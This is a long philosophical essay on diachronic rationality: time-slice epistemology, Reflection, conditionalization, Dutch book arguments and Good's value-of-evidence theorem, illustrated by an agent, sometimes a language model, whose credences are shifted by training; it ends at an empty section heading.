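Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns credences to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. They treat each credence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Their standard of rationality, the logical induction criterion, is roughly that no trader using an efficient strategy and risking only a limited amount can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices. This is weaker than a ban on Dutch books, under which an agent would count as irrational if it lost to a bookmaker who had just finished a calculation first.

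They prove that any process meeting this criterion, which they call a logical inductor, learns to trust its future credences. Roughly, its present credence in a statement, conditional on its later credence being above some level, is at least about that level. If this kept failing, a trader could buy shares at a low price on the condition that the later price would be high, and then sell them at that later price. The idea is close to van Fraassen's second Dutch book, but the inductor's trust is approximate, which helps it avoid paradoxes about statements that refer to its own credences.

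The theorem is about the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical and that their guarantees may take a very long time to apply. The theorem also covers only the credences that the inductor's own process would produce. If someone overwrites the memory of the computer running the inductor, the new contents are not the output of that process. The theorem would therefore give an inductor that foresaw fixed training a reason to trust the credence it would have reached by thinking for another week, but no reason to trust the 0.9.

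## The view that only the credences of the moment can be judged

Conditionalization, as philosophers usually state it, ties an agent's credences to the ones it used to have, and Reflection ties them to the ones it expects to have. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, argues that rationality requires neither. On his view, what an agent should believe at any moment depends only on its mental state then. Its earlier and later selves, or time-slices, have no more authority over it than other people do.

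Hedden imagines a physicist, Fickle Frank, who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational in a way that a hall full of physicists who disagree with each other does not. Hedden thinks this is because the physicists may have different evidence, whereas Frank has the same evidence all day, and it can't support a new interpretation every few hours. This would replace the obvious explanation, which is that people have to agree with themselves over time but not with each other.

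### Why the past might not matter

Hedden's main argument uses a puzzle about personal identity. A machine scans a woman in New York, vaporizes her, and builds an exact duplicate of her in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. But if the duplicate in Los Angeles learns something new, she doesn't have to settle that question before deciding what to believe. Conditionalization makes the answer matter, because it ties her to the original's credences only if she is the same person.

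One could instead tie her to whoever is psychologically continuous with her. Hedden replies that this continuity comes in degrees, which is hard to build into a formula for updating. He also sees no reason why continuity with someone should bear on whether that person's opinions are true.

His other argument is that rationality means believing what makes sense from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental states. Forgetting is therefore a problem for conditionalization, as it was for Reflection in Talbott's spaghetti example. Someone who forgets which cereal they ate this morning has learned nothing new about breakfast, so conditionalization requires them to stay certain about the cereal forever.

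Sarah Moss holds a related position. Carr's *Don't Stop Believing* quotes her as calling it naive to read conditionalization literally as a rule about what to believe later, given what one believed earlier. She would rather treat it as a rule about what to believe at a single time, and considers this the charitable way to interpret the people who first proposed it.

### A standard for what the evidence supports

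If an agent's old credences don't constrain its new ones, something else has to. Hedden proposes that there is exactly one rational response to any body of evidence, a claim he calls Uniqueness. In its simplest form, this means that there is a single rational prior P, which measures how plausible each proposition is before any evidence comes in. An agent with total evidence E should then have

credence in X = P(X given E).

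P is a standard, and the agent need never have had P as its credences. In the running example, P gives X a probability of 0.3 on the agent's initial background evidence about the test. After a good report, the agent's total evidence is that background plus the report, and P gives X a probability of 0.7. Conditionalizing would have produced the same result. The two rules always agree for an agent that follows Hedden's rule and only ever gains evidence, but they give different results when it loses evidence.

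Hedden's rule also offers a solution to Weisberg's problem with the tinted lamp. In Hedden's version, someone sees a red jellybean and then hears that they are colour-blind. Hedden suggests that "the jellybean is red" was part of their evidence but no longer is, so their credence in it falls. This gives the right result, but a theory of evidence would still have to explain why the proposition is no longer part of their evidence.

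Many philosophers doubt that there is only one rational prior, and attempts to derive one from a few formal principles have failed. Hedden answers that the constraints on priors can also be informal, such as a preference for hypotheses that are simpler or explain more. When these preferences conflict and there is no right way to weigh them, he thinks the agent should have an imprecise credence that covers all the reasonable weightings. If those weightings supported anything from 0.2 to 0.6 for X, a credence of exactly 0.9 would be wrong, and even exactly 0.3 would be more precise than the evidence supports.

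### Deferring to experts

Hedden replaces Reflection with a rule about experts. An agent regards someone as an expert if it believes they have strictly more evidence than it does and evaluate that evidence rationally. The agent's credence in X should be c on the supposition that an expert has credence c in X. The expert may be a meteorologist, the agent's future self, or its past self if that self knew things the agent has since forgotten.

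An agent facing informative training can treat its later self as an expert. After slanted training, its later self will have read the report but will evaluate it badly, so that self isn't an expert. The agent should correct for the slant, as it would with a colleague known to exaggerate.

Even a perfectly rational later self may not deserve complete deference. Hedden uses Timothy Williamson's example of three equally likely possibilities, A, B and C. If A is true, the agent will learn only that A or C is true. If B is true, it will learn only that B or C is true. If C is true, it will learn that C is true. Its later credence in "A or B" will therefore be 1/2 if A or B is true, and 0 if C is. So its present credence in "A or B", conditional on this later credence being 1/2, should be 1. The later self can't draw the same conclusion because it can't tell exactly what its evidence is. Hedden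 concedes that his rule fails here, but so does Reflection, even when restricted to rational future selves who have lost no evidence.

### Fixed training, with and without the standard

A foreseen shift poses no special problem on this view. The agent's credence in X today should match what its evidence today supports. That evidence includes the fact that fixed training will leave its credence at 0.9, but this fact has no bearing on X, so its credence today should be 0.3. Next week its credence should match the evidence it has then, and the two credences don't have to fit each other.

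Suppose the agent never sees the report, and training moves its credence in X to 0.9. It has learned that the training took place, as it expected, but nothing about X. Its evidence still supports 0.3, so 0.9 is wrong. That credence would be just as wrong for any other agent with the same evidence, including one whose credence had always been 0.9.

Without Uniqueness, the view doesn't support this verdict. Suppose two priors are equally reasonable, and on the agent's evidence one supports a credence of 0.3 and the other 0.9. Then an agent that has the first credence today and the second next week is blameless at both times. If there is anything wrong with switching for no reason, it lies in the relation between the credences at the two times, which can't be judged on this view. Fickle Frank could escape criticism in the same way.

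Hedden mentions a weaker version of his view for people who reject Uniqueness. On this version, an agent should never be *disposed* to abandon its current credences for others, although it may do so because of forgetting or a change of heart. This doesn't help with fixed training, because an agent whose trainers move its credence from 0.3 today to 0.9 next week may have no disposition to abandon either one.

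In *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians*, Cassell discusses a rule of Christopher Meacham's that supplies a standard without a unique prior. The agent considers the credences it may have had earlier and works out what each would yield on its present evidence. It then averages the results, weighting each by how likely it now thinks it is that it had those earlier credences. An agent that remembers starting with a credence of 0.3 in X, and has learned nothing about X since, should return to 0.3. If it thinks it is equally likely to have started at 0.3 or 0.9, it should settle on 0.6. The rule can therefore correct fixed training, but only if the training has not changed the agent's beliefs about its own past.

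Cassell thinks Meacham's rule is too unlike conditionalization to be a real substitute for it, and that Hedden's is too similar. Suppose an agent learns E because E seems true to it. A moment later, E seems false, but the agent remembers that it seemed true before. The agent's total evidence now appears to contain both E and its negation, and it can't conditionalize on that contradiction.

One could answer that the evidence is only that E seemed true at one time and false at another, which is consistent. But then how X seems to an agent after training may also count as evidence. If fixed training makes X feel obviously true, the standard must specify how much weight the agent should give that feeling when it knows where the feeling came from. Presumably the agent should give it none, but that depends on the agent's memory of its training.

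An agent can also have the right credence for a bad reason. Suppose it reads a good report, and random training then happens to leave its credence at 0.7, which is what the evidence supports. Hedden discusses a similar case, in which a blow to the head gives someone the credences they ought to have, and says they still wouldn't be justified in having them. He wants to explain this by the agent's present dispositions rather than its history, for example by whether its credence would be different if its evidence were different.

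### Carr's opposing principle

Carr defends norms that apply over time, and explores an especially strong one called *diachronic evidentialism*, on which an agent should change its epistemic state only by updating on new evidence. By this norm, fixed training involves a fault even if credences of 0.3 and 0.9 are both reasonable on the agent's evidence, because the agent moved from one to the other without new evidence.

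Carr's main objection to the time-slice view is that it allows people to discard evidence. A man with strong opinions about whether capital punishment deters crime learns of a study that counts against them. He then involuntarily loses all his beliefs about the study and remains as confident as before. Carr considers this a standard example of irrationality, but the man's later self isn't ignoring any evidence he still has.

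Hedden accepts results of this kind. He considers someone whose racial bias made them forget the evidence against something they wanted to believe. He holds that they are irrational for having the bias if they still have it, but that if they have lost it, neither they nor their belief need be irrational. He compares them to someone whose bias kept them away from the conferences where they would have heard the contrary evidence, and who has no reason to suspect this.

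The disagreement affects which kinds of training count as making an agent irrational. Suppose the agent reads a report that should lower its credence in X to 0.1. One kind of training raises that credence directly to 0.3. Another erases every trace of the report and lets the agent reason its way back to 0.3. Both violate Carr's principle, but only the first violates Hedden's standard. So trainers could mislead the agent by deleting its evidence without making it irrational in Hedden's sense.

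Carr also describes someone whose whole set of beliefs changes at random every minute. Their credences are coherent at every instant, but when asked where they are from, they say Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph. In a similar case from Hedden, a demon keeps changing someone's experiences and erasing their memory of the changes. Hedden calls the outcome bizarre and unfortunate but not irrational, just as being less than omniscient is unfortunate but not irrational.

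Some of this is a dispute over the word "irrational". Carr doesn't mind whether we call the person from Orlando irrational, as long as we agree that they are doing worse than someone with stable beliefs. But the comparison with omniscience doesn't settle the matter. Carr takes rationality to be what we would want in an ideal gatherer of information, who can't know everything but can keep what they have learned. Such norms can still guide someone who falls short of them. Just as a driver who has broken the speed limit still has to pay the ticket, an agent that can't be coherent over time should at least be coherent now.

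Diachronic evidentialism has the awkward implication that undoing fixed training is irrational too, since putting the agent back from 0.9 to 0.3 is also a change without new evidence. Carr mentions a weaker norm that would avoid this by protecting only credences that were rational in the first place. But to apply it, we have to know whether 0.9 was rational, so we need a standard of evidential support after all.

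### When losing evidence makes credences more accurate

The principle also conflicts with the aim of having accurate credences. Carr develops an example from Christensen in which someone can replace their credences on a topic with those of a better-informed person. In Carr's version, a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have a 3/4 chance of landing heads. The agent sees how the coin lands, and a colleague with the same prior learns whether it is fair. The agent can swap its credences for the colleague's, but it would lose the evidence from the toss, and it doesn't know in advance which credences it will get.

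The coin may be fair or biased and may land heads or tails, so there are four possibilities. Adding the Brier scores for all four gives the following expected inaccuracies.

| What the agent saw | Keeping its credences | Swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.48 | 0.275 |
| Tails | 0.444 | 0.708 |

If the coin landed heads, the agent expects to be more accurate after swapping, although this means giving up something it knows. Greaves and Wallace's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares plans that assign definite credences to each piece of evidence, and the agent can't specify the colleague's credences in advance.

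Carr leaves open whether to keep the strict principle and treat the swap as practically sensible but not epistemically rational, or to adopt a more liberal norm, which allows credences to change only in order to maximize their expected accuracy. Fixed training would not be justified under either response, because by its present credences the agent expects a worse Brier score if it moves to 0.9 (0.57) than if it stays at 0.3 (0.21).

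Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues for keeping some beliefs that one's present evidence no longer supports. In one example, someone starts building an exact duplicate of their own brain in a vat on Monday and activates it on Friday. The duplicate has the same experiences and apparent memories as the builder, so on many accounts of evidence, the builder's evidence on Friday is neutral between being the person and being the brain. Schwarz thinks the builder should still remain confident of being the person, because nothing that happened during the week was a surprise.

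If the builder should become unsure instead, people could reassure themselves in very strange ways. Someone with a lump that might be cancer could have 100 duplicates of themselves built, all with harmless lumps. They would then be about 99 percent confident of being one of the duplicates, and so of being healthy. This hardly seems a rational way to stop worrying.

Schwarz's rule is roughly that one shouldn't revise one's beliefs in response to expected news. Before fixed training, the rule supports planning to keep a credence of 0.3. But after training, it seems to support keeping a credence of 0.9, since the agent gets no surprising news then either. Schwarz allows for a possible exception when agents have reason to doubt their own rationality, and an agent that remembers its training has such a reason.

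### Fine-tuning as something that happens to a model

In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues reach a similar position about language models, though they don't reject norms over time in general. They accept conditionalization as a natural norm for people but deny that it applies to current language models, whose beliefs engineers can change by fine-tuning (further training after the initial training on text) or by editing the model directly.

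They start with the question of whether models have beliefs at all. A belief is defective if it is false. A model that has only learned to predict text does its job when its predictions match the text, whether or not the text is true, so its internal states may not be beliefs even if they represent the world. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can give those states truth as a standard, and they may then count as beliefs. (Hofweber and colleagues measure the strength of such a belief by how probable the model makes a "yes" compared with a "no".)

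Conditionalization also requires evidence. People get evidence by perceiving the world or learning from others, and Hofweber and colleagues find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. Even a model trained on images might have been trained on comic books, which wouldn't give it the ability to perceive anything. They conclude that fine-tuning modifies the model from outside and is not a rational process from the model's own point of view.

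Proponents of this view still think that a truth-seeking model's credences should be coherent after training, however it came to have them. Suppose fixed training raises a model's credence in X to 0.9 but leaves its credence in not-X at 0.7. The Brier scores for the two credences add up to 0.50 if X is true and 0.90 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72, which is better in both cases. James Joyce proved that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative like this.

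But coherence doesn't determine which credences the model should adopt. It could keep its credence of 0.9 in X and lower its credence in not-X to 0.1, or return to 0.3 in X and 0.7 in not-X. Like Hedden's agent without Uniqueness, a model that follows only these norms has no reason to reject the 0.9.

The argument that fine-tuning isn't a rational process is weaker if training text is testimony about the world. Much of that text was written by people trying to tell others something, and Hofweber and colleagues count communication as a source of evidence for people. They could reply that a model trained on testimony hasn't necessarily responded to it as testimony. That seems right, but then how the change depends on what the text says matters much more than the fact that the change came from outside. The rusty piton changed Al's beliefs from outside too. It is also harder to deny that a model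 has evidence when nobody is modifying it, as when it reads a document supplied with a question or runs a program and looks at the output.

Foreseeing the change doesn't make it reasoning, just as the sirens' song wasn't an argument even though Ulysses foresaw its effect. But foresight does make other norms relevant. Suppose a model learns today that training will raise its credence in X to 0.9. A rule like Hedden's rule about experts can determine what the model should believe today without comparing its credences over time. If the model still remembers the forecast after training, it has a reason to distrust its credence of 0.9.

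Coherence alone doesn't require the model to act on that reason. A model could be certain that only training had changed its credence in X and that its evidence supports 0.3, and still have credence 0.9 without breaking any law of probability. To criticize it, we need a norm that connects its credences with its evidence, and therefore some account of what a model's evidence is.

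## Whether a foreseeable loss shows irrationality

Van Fraassen's Dutch book argument for Reflection has the same structure as the Lewis–Teller Dutch book argument for conditionalization. Anyone who rejects Reflection because of cases like LSQ therefore has to explain what is wrong with van Fraassen's argument and whether the Lewis–Teller argument has the same fault.

We can compare their explanations using two agents. Both have credence 1/3 that the report is good, and credence 0.7 in X given a good report. The *planner* intends to move to 0.9 on a good report. The *trainee* intends to move to 0.7, but knows that its training will leave it at 0.9. For simplicity, assume that both will move correctly to 0.1 on a bad report.

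The Lewis–Teller book costs each agent $0.067, so if only one of them is irrational, the size and certainty of the loss can't show which one. Against the trainee, the bookmaker can make the bets depend on either the report or the trainee's later credence, because that credence will be 0.9 exactly when the report is good.

### Two people and one bookmaker

Suppose Ann has credence 0.3 in X and Ben has credence 0.9. A bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays $1 if X is true from Ann for $0.30 and sell it to Ben for $0.90. Between them they lose $0.60 whether or not X is true. The loss comes from their disagreement and doesn't make either of them irrational.

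David Christensen argued in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991) that the same goes for one agent at two times. As Briggs explains his view, believing something today and its negation tomorrow is like one person believing it while another denies it, and only beliefs held at the same time can be truly inconsistent. On this view, the trainee is not inconsistent, because it will not have its credence of 0.9 until next week.

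Christensen meant his argument to apply to Dutch books over time in general, but it is less convincing for the planner. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, points out that these books test an agent's strategy, meaning its credences today together with a rule for revising them. He thinks people who look only at the credences on two different days will understandably doubt that the books show anything. The planner has its whole strategy today. It thinks a good report supports 0.7 but intends to respond with 0.9, so the conflict is within one agent at one time.

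With this correction, the comparison with Ann and Ben distinguishes the planner from the trainee, but it gives no reason to object to an agent that drifts from 0.3 to 0.9 without a plan. Briggs considers this too lenient, because people use their credences for inference and planning, which requires their earlier and later selves to cohere more than two strangers do. Briggs would allow changes of mind, but not a policy for changing one's mind that is senseless by one's present standards, which the planner has adopted and the trainee hasn't.

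### Seeing the second bet coming

Isaac Levi (1987) and Maher deny that an agent that looks ahead would lose the money at all. Suppose Maher's drinker is sure, while sober, that they couldn't drive safely after ten drinks, and thinks there is an even chance of having that many tonight. A bookmaker offers them a bet with these payoffs:

| Outcome | First bet | Second bet, offered only if they get drunk | Total |
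|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk, can drive safely | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Drunk, can't drive safely | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Not drunk | −1 | no bet | −1 |

While sober, the person expects to gain half a unit on average from the first bet alone. But if they foresee that they will accept the second bet when drunk, they can work out that taking the first guarantees a loss of one unit, so they will decline it.

Maher compares the second bet to a tax. Someone with credence 1/2 in rain may refuse an even-money bet on it if they would have to pay tax on their winnings and couldn't deduct their losses. Refusing doesn't show that their credence differs from 1/2. Similarly, an agent can refuse the first bet while still having the credences that made it look attractive.

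Maher considers two ways to repair the Dutch book argument. The bookmaker could leave the person unsure whether the second bet will come, and the person might then accept the first. But the loss would no longer be certain, and it is not irrational to risk a loss for a likely gain. Alternatively, one could claim that rational people never expect to make choices that they now consider bad. Maher replies that this is false of anyone who might involuntarily take a mind-altering drug. The claim also amounts to assuming Reflection, which makes the argument circular.

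Skyrms finds a gap in Maher's reasoning, which assumes that the bookmaker will stop offering bets if the agent refuses the early ones. If the planner or the trainee refuses them and the report is good, the bookmaker can still offer a ticket on X for $0.90, and the agent will buy it. Refusing the early bets therefore has an expected cost of $0.067, the same as the guaranteed loss. If the bookmaker pays a tiny premium for each bet, the agent will prefer to accept all of them, even though it foresees the whole scheme.

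If the bookmaker started with the same credences as the agent and conditionalizes, he also has a reason to come back after a good report. He then values the ticket at $0.70, so he expects to profit by selling it for $0.90.

Skyrms's reply restores the Dutch book, but it also makes the loss look less like a sign of irrationality. A trainee that accepts all three bets chooses its best option. It trades a gamble with an expected cost of $0.067 for a certain cost of the same amount, much as people do when they buy insurance.

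Skyrms considers an agent that chooses its updating rule before dealing with the bookmaker. The agent expects to break even if it chooses to conditionalize and to lose if it chooses any other rule. The planner had this choice and chose badly, whereas the trainee never had it.

This way of separating the agents makes the requirement to conditionalize a practical one. If someone offered the planner a dollar to adopt its plan, the plan would be worth having. Skyrms accepts this and agrees with Maher that rationality doesn't require coherence whatever the consequences. He also denies that Ulysses should become sure today that it will be safe to sail if he hears the sirens, just to make his later change of mind agree with conditionalization. That change to his present credences would itself need a justification.

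### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs accepts that Dutch books can reveal incoherence over time, but argues that some reveal only *self-doubt*. Believing both P and not-P is incoherent, because the two beliefs can't both be true. Someone who believes that they hold both beliefs is only doubting themselves. They must be wrong about either P or their own mind, but what they suspect about themselves could be true.

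Briggs tells which of these faults a book reveals by checking how the agent's actual bets would have paid in other possible cases, including cases where the agent would have had different credences and so made different bets. If the bets lose in all of these cases, the agent is incoherent. If they lose only where the agent's credences would have led it to make them, the book reveals self-doubt.

Suppose the bookmaker makes the bets depend on the trainee's later credence, and that credence ends up at 0.1. The trainee has then made only the two early bets and has lost $0.067. If its credence had instead been 0.9 and X had been false, the same two bets would have paid $0.70 and $0.133, a gain of $0.833. By Briggs's test, the book therefore reveals only self-doubt.

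The Lewis–Teller book depends on the report. Briggs assumes that the agent can't be mistaken about its evidence, so if the planner has learned that the report is bad, the test covers only cases where it is bad. The planner loses in all of them, so the book reveals incoherence.

Briggs doesn't think self-doubt has to be a fault. If someone might force you to take LSQ, you ought to doubt your future judgment. Briggs keeps Reflection for agents that are certain they will conditionalize on true evidence, and offers a formula called *Distorted Reflection* for everyone else:

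credence in X, given that one's later credence will be r = r − D.

D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence its evidence will support. For each thing the agent might have learned if it ends up at r, the difference is r minus the credence that evidence would support. D is the average of these differences, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, if Persi the magician reports heads, his listener will become certain of heads. But there is a 10 percent chance that he is only guessing, so the report supports a credence of 0.95, and D is 0.05. If Persi speaks faster when he guesses, a slow report supports certainty and a fast one supports only 0.5. One report in ten is fast, so D is a tenth of 0.5, or 0.05, and dividing the evidence more finely hasn't changed it.

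For the trainee, D is 0.2, so its credence in X, given that its later credence will be 0.9, should be 0.7. Sometimes D is zero because the agent expects its overreactions and underreactions to evidence to cancel out. The agent then satisfies Reflection even if it expects large errors, which Briggs regards as something of a lucky coincidence.

Distorted Reflection follows from the probability axioms alone, because D always equals r minus the agent's present credence in X given r. Any agent with coherent credences therefore satisfies it, including both of our agents. It helps an agent work out how far to trust its later self, but it doesn't show whether an agent that foresees a distortion is irrational.

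Briggs's test doesn't cleanly separate the planner from the trainee. It distinguishes failing to conditionalize from suspecting that one will fail, and the trainee will do both. If the bookmaker makes the bets depend on the report, he can use the Lewis–Teller book against the trainee, which then counts as incoherent. Only an agent that fears the training but will in fact conditionalize shows mere self-doubt.

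### Knowing one's later credence

Mahtani (2012) argues in *Diachronic Dutch Books* that Briggs's test is too strict. She changes Talbott's spaghetti example so that the diner only suspects they will forget tonight's dinner. Next year someone will offer them a bet on what they ate, and their response will show them their credence, which will then be part of their evidence.

Briggs's test excludes cases that conflict with the agent's evidence, so it leaves out the cases in which the bets would have made money, and the diner counts as incoherent. But the same diner would count as merely self-doubting if they weren't going to find out their own credence. It is hard to see how this extra self-knowledge could make them incoherent.

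Mahtani reports that Briggs accepted this result in correspondence. On Briggs's view, a coherent agent has to know that it will conditionalize, and doing so by luck isn't enough. Mahtani replies with the example of someone watching a chess game. A very reliable chess master tells her that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. She quickly works through the moves and correctly identifies the player, but she isn't quite certain that she reasoned correctly. It would be unreasonable to call her incoherent for this. Mahtani concludes that the Dutch book arguments for conditionalization and Reflection either both succeed or both fail.

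In 2015, Mahtani proposed another way to tell whether a foreseeable loss shows irrationality. In logic, a contradiction is false whatever its non-logical words mean. By analogy, a genuine Dutch book should make the agent lose money however we reinterpret the non-logical words in the bets. Van Fraassen's Dutch book fails this test. If "my later credence is 0.9" meant that the credence was 0.45, the bookmaker's late bet would no longer cancel the agent's winnings on the early ones.

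Rescorla seems right to object that people bet on propositions, not on sentences without a fixed meaning, so the agent would be making a different bet if the words meant something else. If Mahtani's standard does let the Lewis–Teller Dutch book count as evidence of irrationality, that book can still be used against the trainee, so the standard doesn't distinguish between our agents.

In the later paper *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, Mahtani gives up looking for a single correct meaning of "guaranteed loss". The phrase could mean a loss in every metaphysically possible case. On standard accounts of names, George Orwell couldn't have been anyone other than Eric Blair, so anyone who is unsure that they were the same person can be sold a bet that loses in every such case. The phrase could also mean a loss in every case where the agent has its actual credences. Then anyone who is unsure of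 their own credences can be made to lose, because they would accept less than a dollar for a ticket that pays the buyer a dollar if those credences are what they in fact are.

Mahtani considers combining the different meanings, accepting all of them or choosing one, and finds problems with each approach. She concludes that neither Dutch book theorems nor accuracy theorems can justify any principle of rationality. This removes the case against the trainee, but someone who only wanted to reject Reflection would have to give up much more, including the case against the planner and well-known arguments that credences should obey the probability axioms.

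### What the bookmaker has to know

Rescorla prefers to count a loss as sure only if it occurs in every outcome the agent regards as possible. By this standard, van Fraassen's book doesn't guarantee a loss, because the bookmaker might misread the agent's later credence. Suppose the trainee's credence is 0.9 and X is false, but the bookmaker thinks the credence is lower and doesn't offer the last bet. The trainee then keeps the $0.833 from the early bets.

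Van Fraassen could reply that the agent will surely know its own credence, and that the bookmaker should be allowed to know whatever the agent knows. Rescorla answers that people make mistakes about their own minds. For example, a defence attorney who is confident that his client is guilty may convince himself that he doubts it.

The two books differ in an important way if we don't assume that people know their own credences. Rescorla's improved version of the Lewis–Teller book works even if the agent and the bookmaker are both wrong about the report. No such book works against an agent that violates Reflection but conditionalizes.

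Suppose an agent becomes certain that its new credence in X is 0.9, and conditionalizes on this. Its earlier credence in X, conditional on its new credence being 0.9, was 0.7, so its new credence is in fact 0.7. The agent is wrong about its own credence, but it will refuse to pay $0.90 for the ticket, so the bookmaker's scheme fails. Rescorla proves that no other scheme can guarantee a loss for an agent that conditionalizes, if its credences obey the probability axioms and it becomes certain of one member of a known partition. He leaves open whether the Lewis–Teller book is a good argument for conditionalization.

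This is the best explanation so far of how someone can accept the Lewis–Teller book without accepting Reflection. But it doesn't help the trainee, which won't conditionalize and will pay $0.90 for the ticket. The bookmaker also doesn't need to know the trainee's credence on the day, since he can rely on the report. Rescorla's model includes an agent's dispositions to change its credences but not where they came from. To clear the trainee of irrationality, Rescorla would have to add that a disposition installed by someone else doesn't count as the agent's own updating rule.

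Van Fraassen (2023), in *Reflection and conditionalization*, grants that Rescorla's results are valuable but defends principles that Rescorla rejects. He bases his defence on the practical requirements that coherent credences and updating policies must meet. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, discuss one of van Fraassen's arguments, which concerns people who don't know their own credences. Such a person might say that rain is 40 percent likely and that they have no idea how likely they think it is, which sounds as strange as Moore's sentence about rain.

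### Learning from one's own bets

Zollman and Dorst think the remark sounds strange only because we assume that "40 percent" reliably expresses the speaker's credence. If the speaker says that 40 percent is just a guess, and that their real credence may be 30 or 50 percent, the remark is not paradoxical. They argue that the dispute over Reflection depends on the same assumption, that agents are known to act reliably on their credences.

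In their example, an agent has credence 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads. If it does, the agent will become certain of heads, but if it lands tails, the agent's credence will stay at 0.5. The agent's expected later credence in heads is therefore 0.75, so it violates Reflection. Zollman and Dorst distinguish two agents that fit this description:

- The *unstable* agent will always know its own credence. If the coin lands tails, it will know that it is still uncertain, and it will take seriously the possibility that the coin landed heads without making it certain. Before the toss it had given this possibility credence zero.
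- The *non-introspective* agent won't always know its own credence. If the coin lands tails, it will be uncertain without knowing that it is, so it can't infer from its uncertainty that the coin landed tails.

Today a bookmaker gives the agent $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. Tomorrow he asks the agent's price for the same kind of ticket. If the price is $1, the coin has landed heads and the agent owes $1 on the first ticket. If it is $0.50, the coin has landed tails, and he sells the agent two worthless tickets for $0.50 each. The agent loses $0.50 either way.

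The unstable agent has no defence against the loss, but the non-introspective agent does. It can notice that it is about to quote $0.50, realize that it would do this only if the coin had landed tails, and become certain of tails. It then avoids the loss, but it also stops violating Reflection. So if agents are known to act reliably on their credences, a violation caused by poor self-knowledge lasts only until the agent does something that reveals its credences.

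If the bookmaker has to fix all his offers in advance and can't react to what the agent does, he can still guarantee himself a profit from the unstable agent, but no longer from the non-introspective one. Zollman and Dorst don't decide which version of the book is the right test of coherence.

Violations can last longer if the link between credence and action is noisy. An agent with credence 0.6 might act on 0.6 plus a random error, and then it can't work out its exact credence from the bets it accepts. But it is hard to define a Dutch book for such an agent, because even one with credence 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails will sometimes refuse a bet by chance, so no loss is certain. Zollman and Dorst suggest looking at the agent's credences without the noise, but they leave open how much the agent and the bookmaker should know about those credences.

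Poor self-knowledge doesn't excuse the planner's or the trainee's loss, because both will know that their credence is 0.9, and knowing this won't change it. Zollman and Dorst note that if an agent violates Reflection and is sure to know its later credences, it can lose even to a bookmaker who fixes his offers in advance. On their account, both agents are therefore incoherent.

They make an exception for changes that an agent couldn't have anticipated, such as secret interference by an evil neurosurgeon, because the resulting loss isn't foreseeable. But suppose nobody tells the trainee about its training. It expects its credence to move to 0.7, but it ends up at 0.9, and no bookmaker who knows only what the trainee knows can guarantee a profit. With this exception, warning the trainee and changing nothing else makes it incoherent, which is strange because the warning only replaces a false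 belief with a true one.

### What would settle the matter

Anyone who thinks the warned trainee is irrational should be able to say what it ought to change today. It could raise to 0.9 its credence in X given a good report, but nothing about the report supports this. It could refuse the early bets, but as Skyrms showed, it would expect to lose just as much. The trainee already has the right plan, whereas the planner can avoid the loss by dropping its plan.

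A foreseeable loss therefore seems to show irrationality only when the agent could have chosen something better by its own standards. This condition distinguishes the planner from the trainee, but the Lewis–Teller Dutch book then supports a norm for plans and policies, not for every change of credence an agent undergoes. A defense of the stronger norm needs another argument to show that an agent can be irrational because of dispositions someone else gave it.

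A harder case for both positions is a trainee whose training changes its plan, so that it sincerely intends to respond to good reports with a credence of 0.9. This trainee differs from the planner only in how it got its plan. If the two are equally irrational, the origin of a plan doesn't matter. If the trainee is less irrational, the origin does matter, and no Dutch book can settle whether an agent is irrational, because the bookmaker can offer the same bets to any two agents with the same prices.

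## When a foreseen change of credence is worth accepting

An agent that can't stop its training from changing its credences can still use its present credences to judge whether the change would leave it better or worse off. This is a different question from whether the later credences are rational. For example, people sometimes have good reason to consult an adviser they know they will trust too much.

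### Free evidence

The standard result is a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967. An agent that conditionalizes never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before making a decision, and it expects to do better if the evidence might change that decision. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in notes from the 1920s that he never published, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) points to another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

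Suppose someone offers the agent in the running example a ticket for $0.50 that pays $1 if X is true. Buying it has an expected gain of $0.20 given a good report and an expected loss of $0.40 given a bad one. If the agent decides before the report, it would lose $0.20 on average by buying, so it declines and gets nothing. If it waits, it can buy after a good report and decline after a bad one. A good report has a probability of one third, so the expected gain from waiting is about $0.067.

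The general proof has the same structure. Let U(A, e) be the expected utility of an act A given a report e. Then

value of deciding now = the maximum over A of Σ P(e) × U(A, e)

value of deciding after the report = Σ P(e) × the maximum over A of U(A, e).

After any report, the agent could still choose the act that is best now, so the expected value of choosing after the report can't be lower than that of choosing now. It is higher if no single act is best after every report. If the ticket cost only $0.05, the agent would buy it after either report, so seeing the report would be worth nothing.

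Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* states the assumptions. Evidence is free only if looking at it costs nothing and changes neither the relevant facts nor the available options. Lighting a match to check that it is dry fails this condition, because the test uses up the match. The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalize and then choose what its new credences recommend. A prisoner can't be certain of this if their captor is about to insert a worm into their brain that will make them conditionalize on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. With such a worm, the agent in the running example would buy the $0.50 ticket only after a bad report, so it would expect to lose about $0.27 by looking.

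Some philosophers think the theorem fails more widely. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion clearly false and looks for the problem in the proof's presuppositions. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise credences, at least on the plausible existing decision theories for such agents. The agent in the running example has exact credences, so its difficulty is simpler. It can't assume that it will conditionalize, because it may know that its training will prevent this.

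### Learning without a proposition

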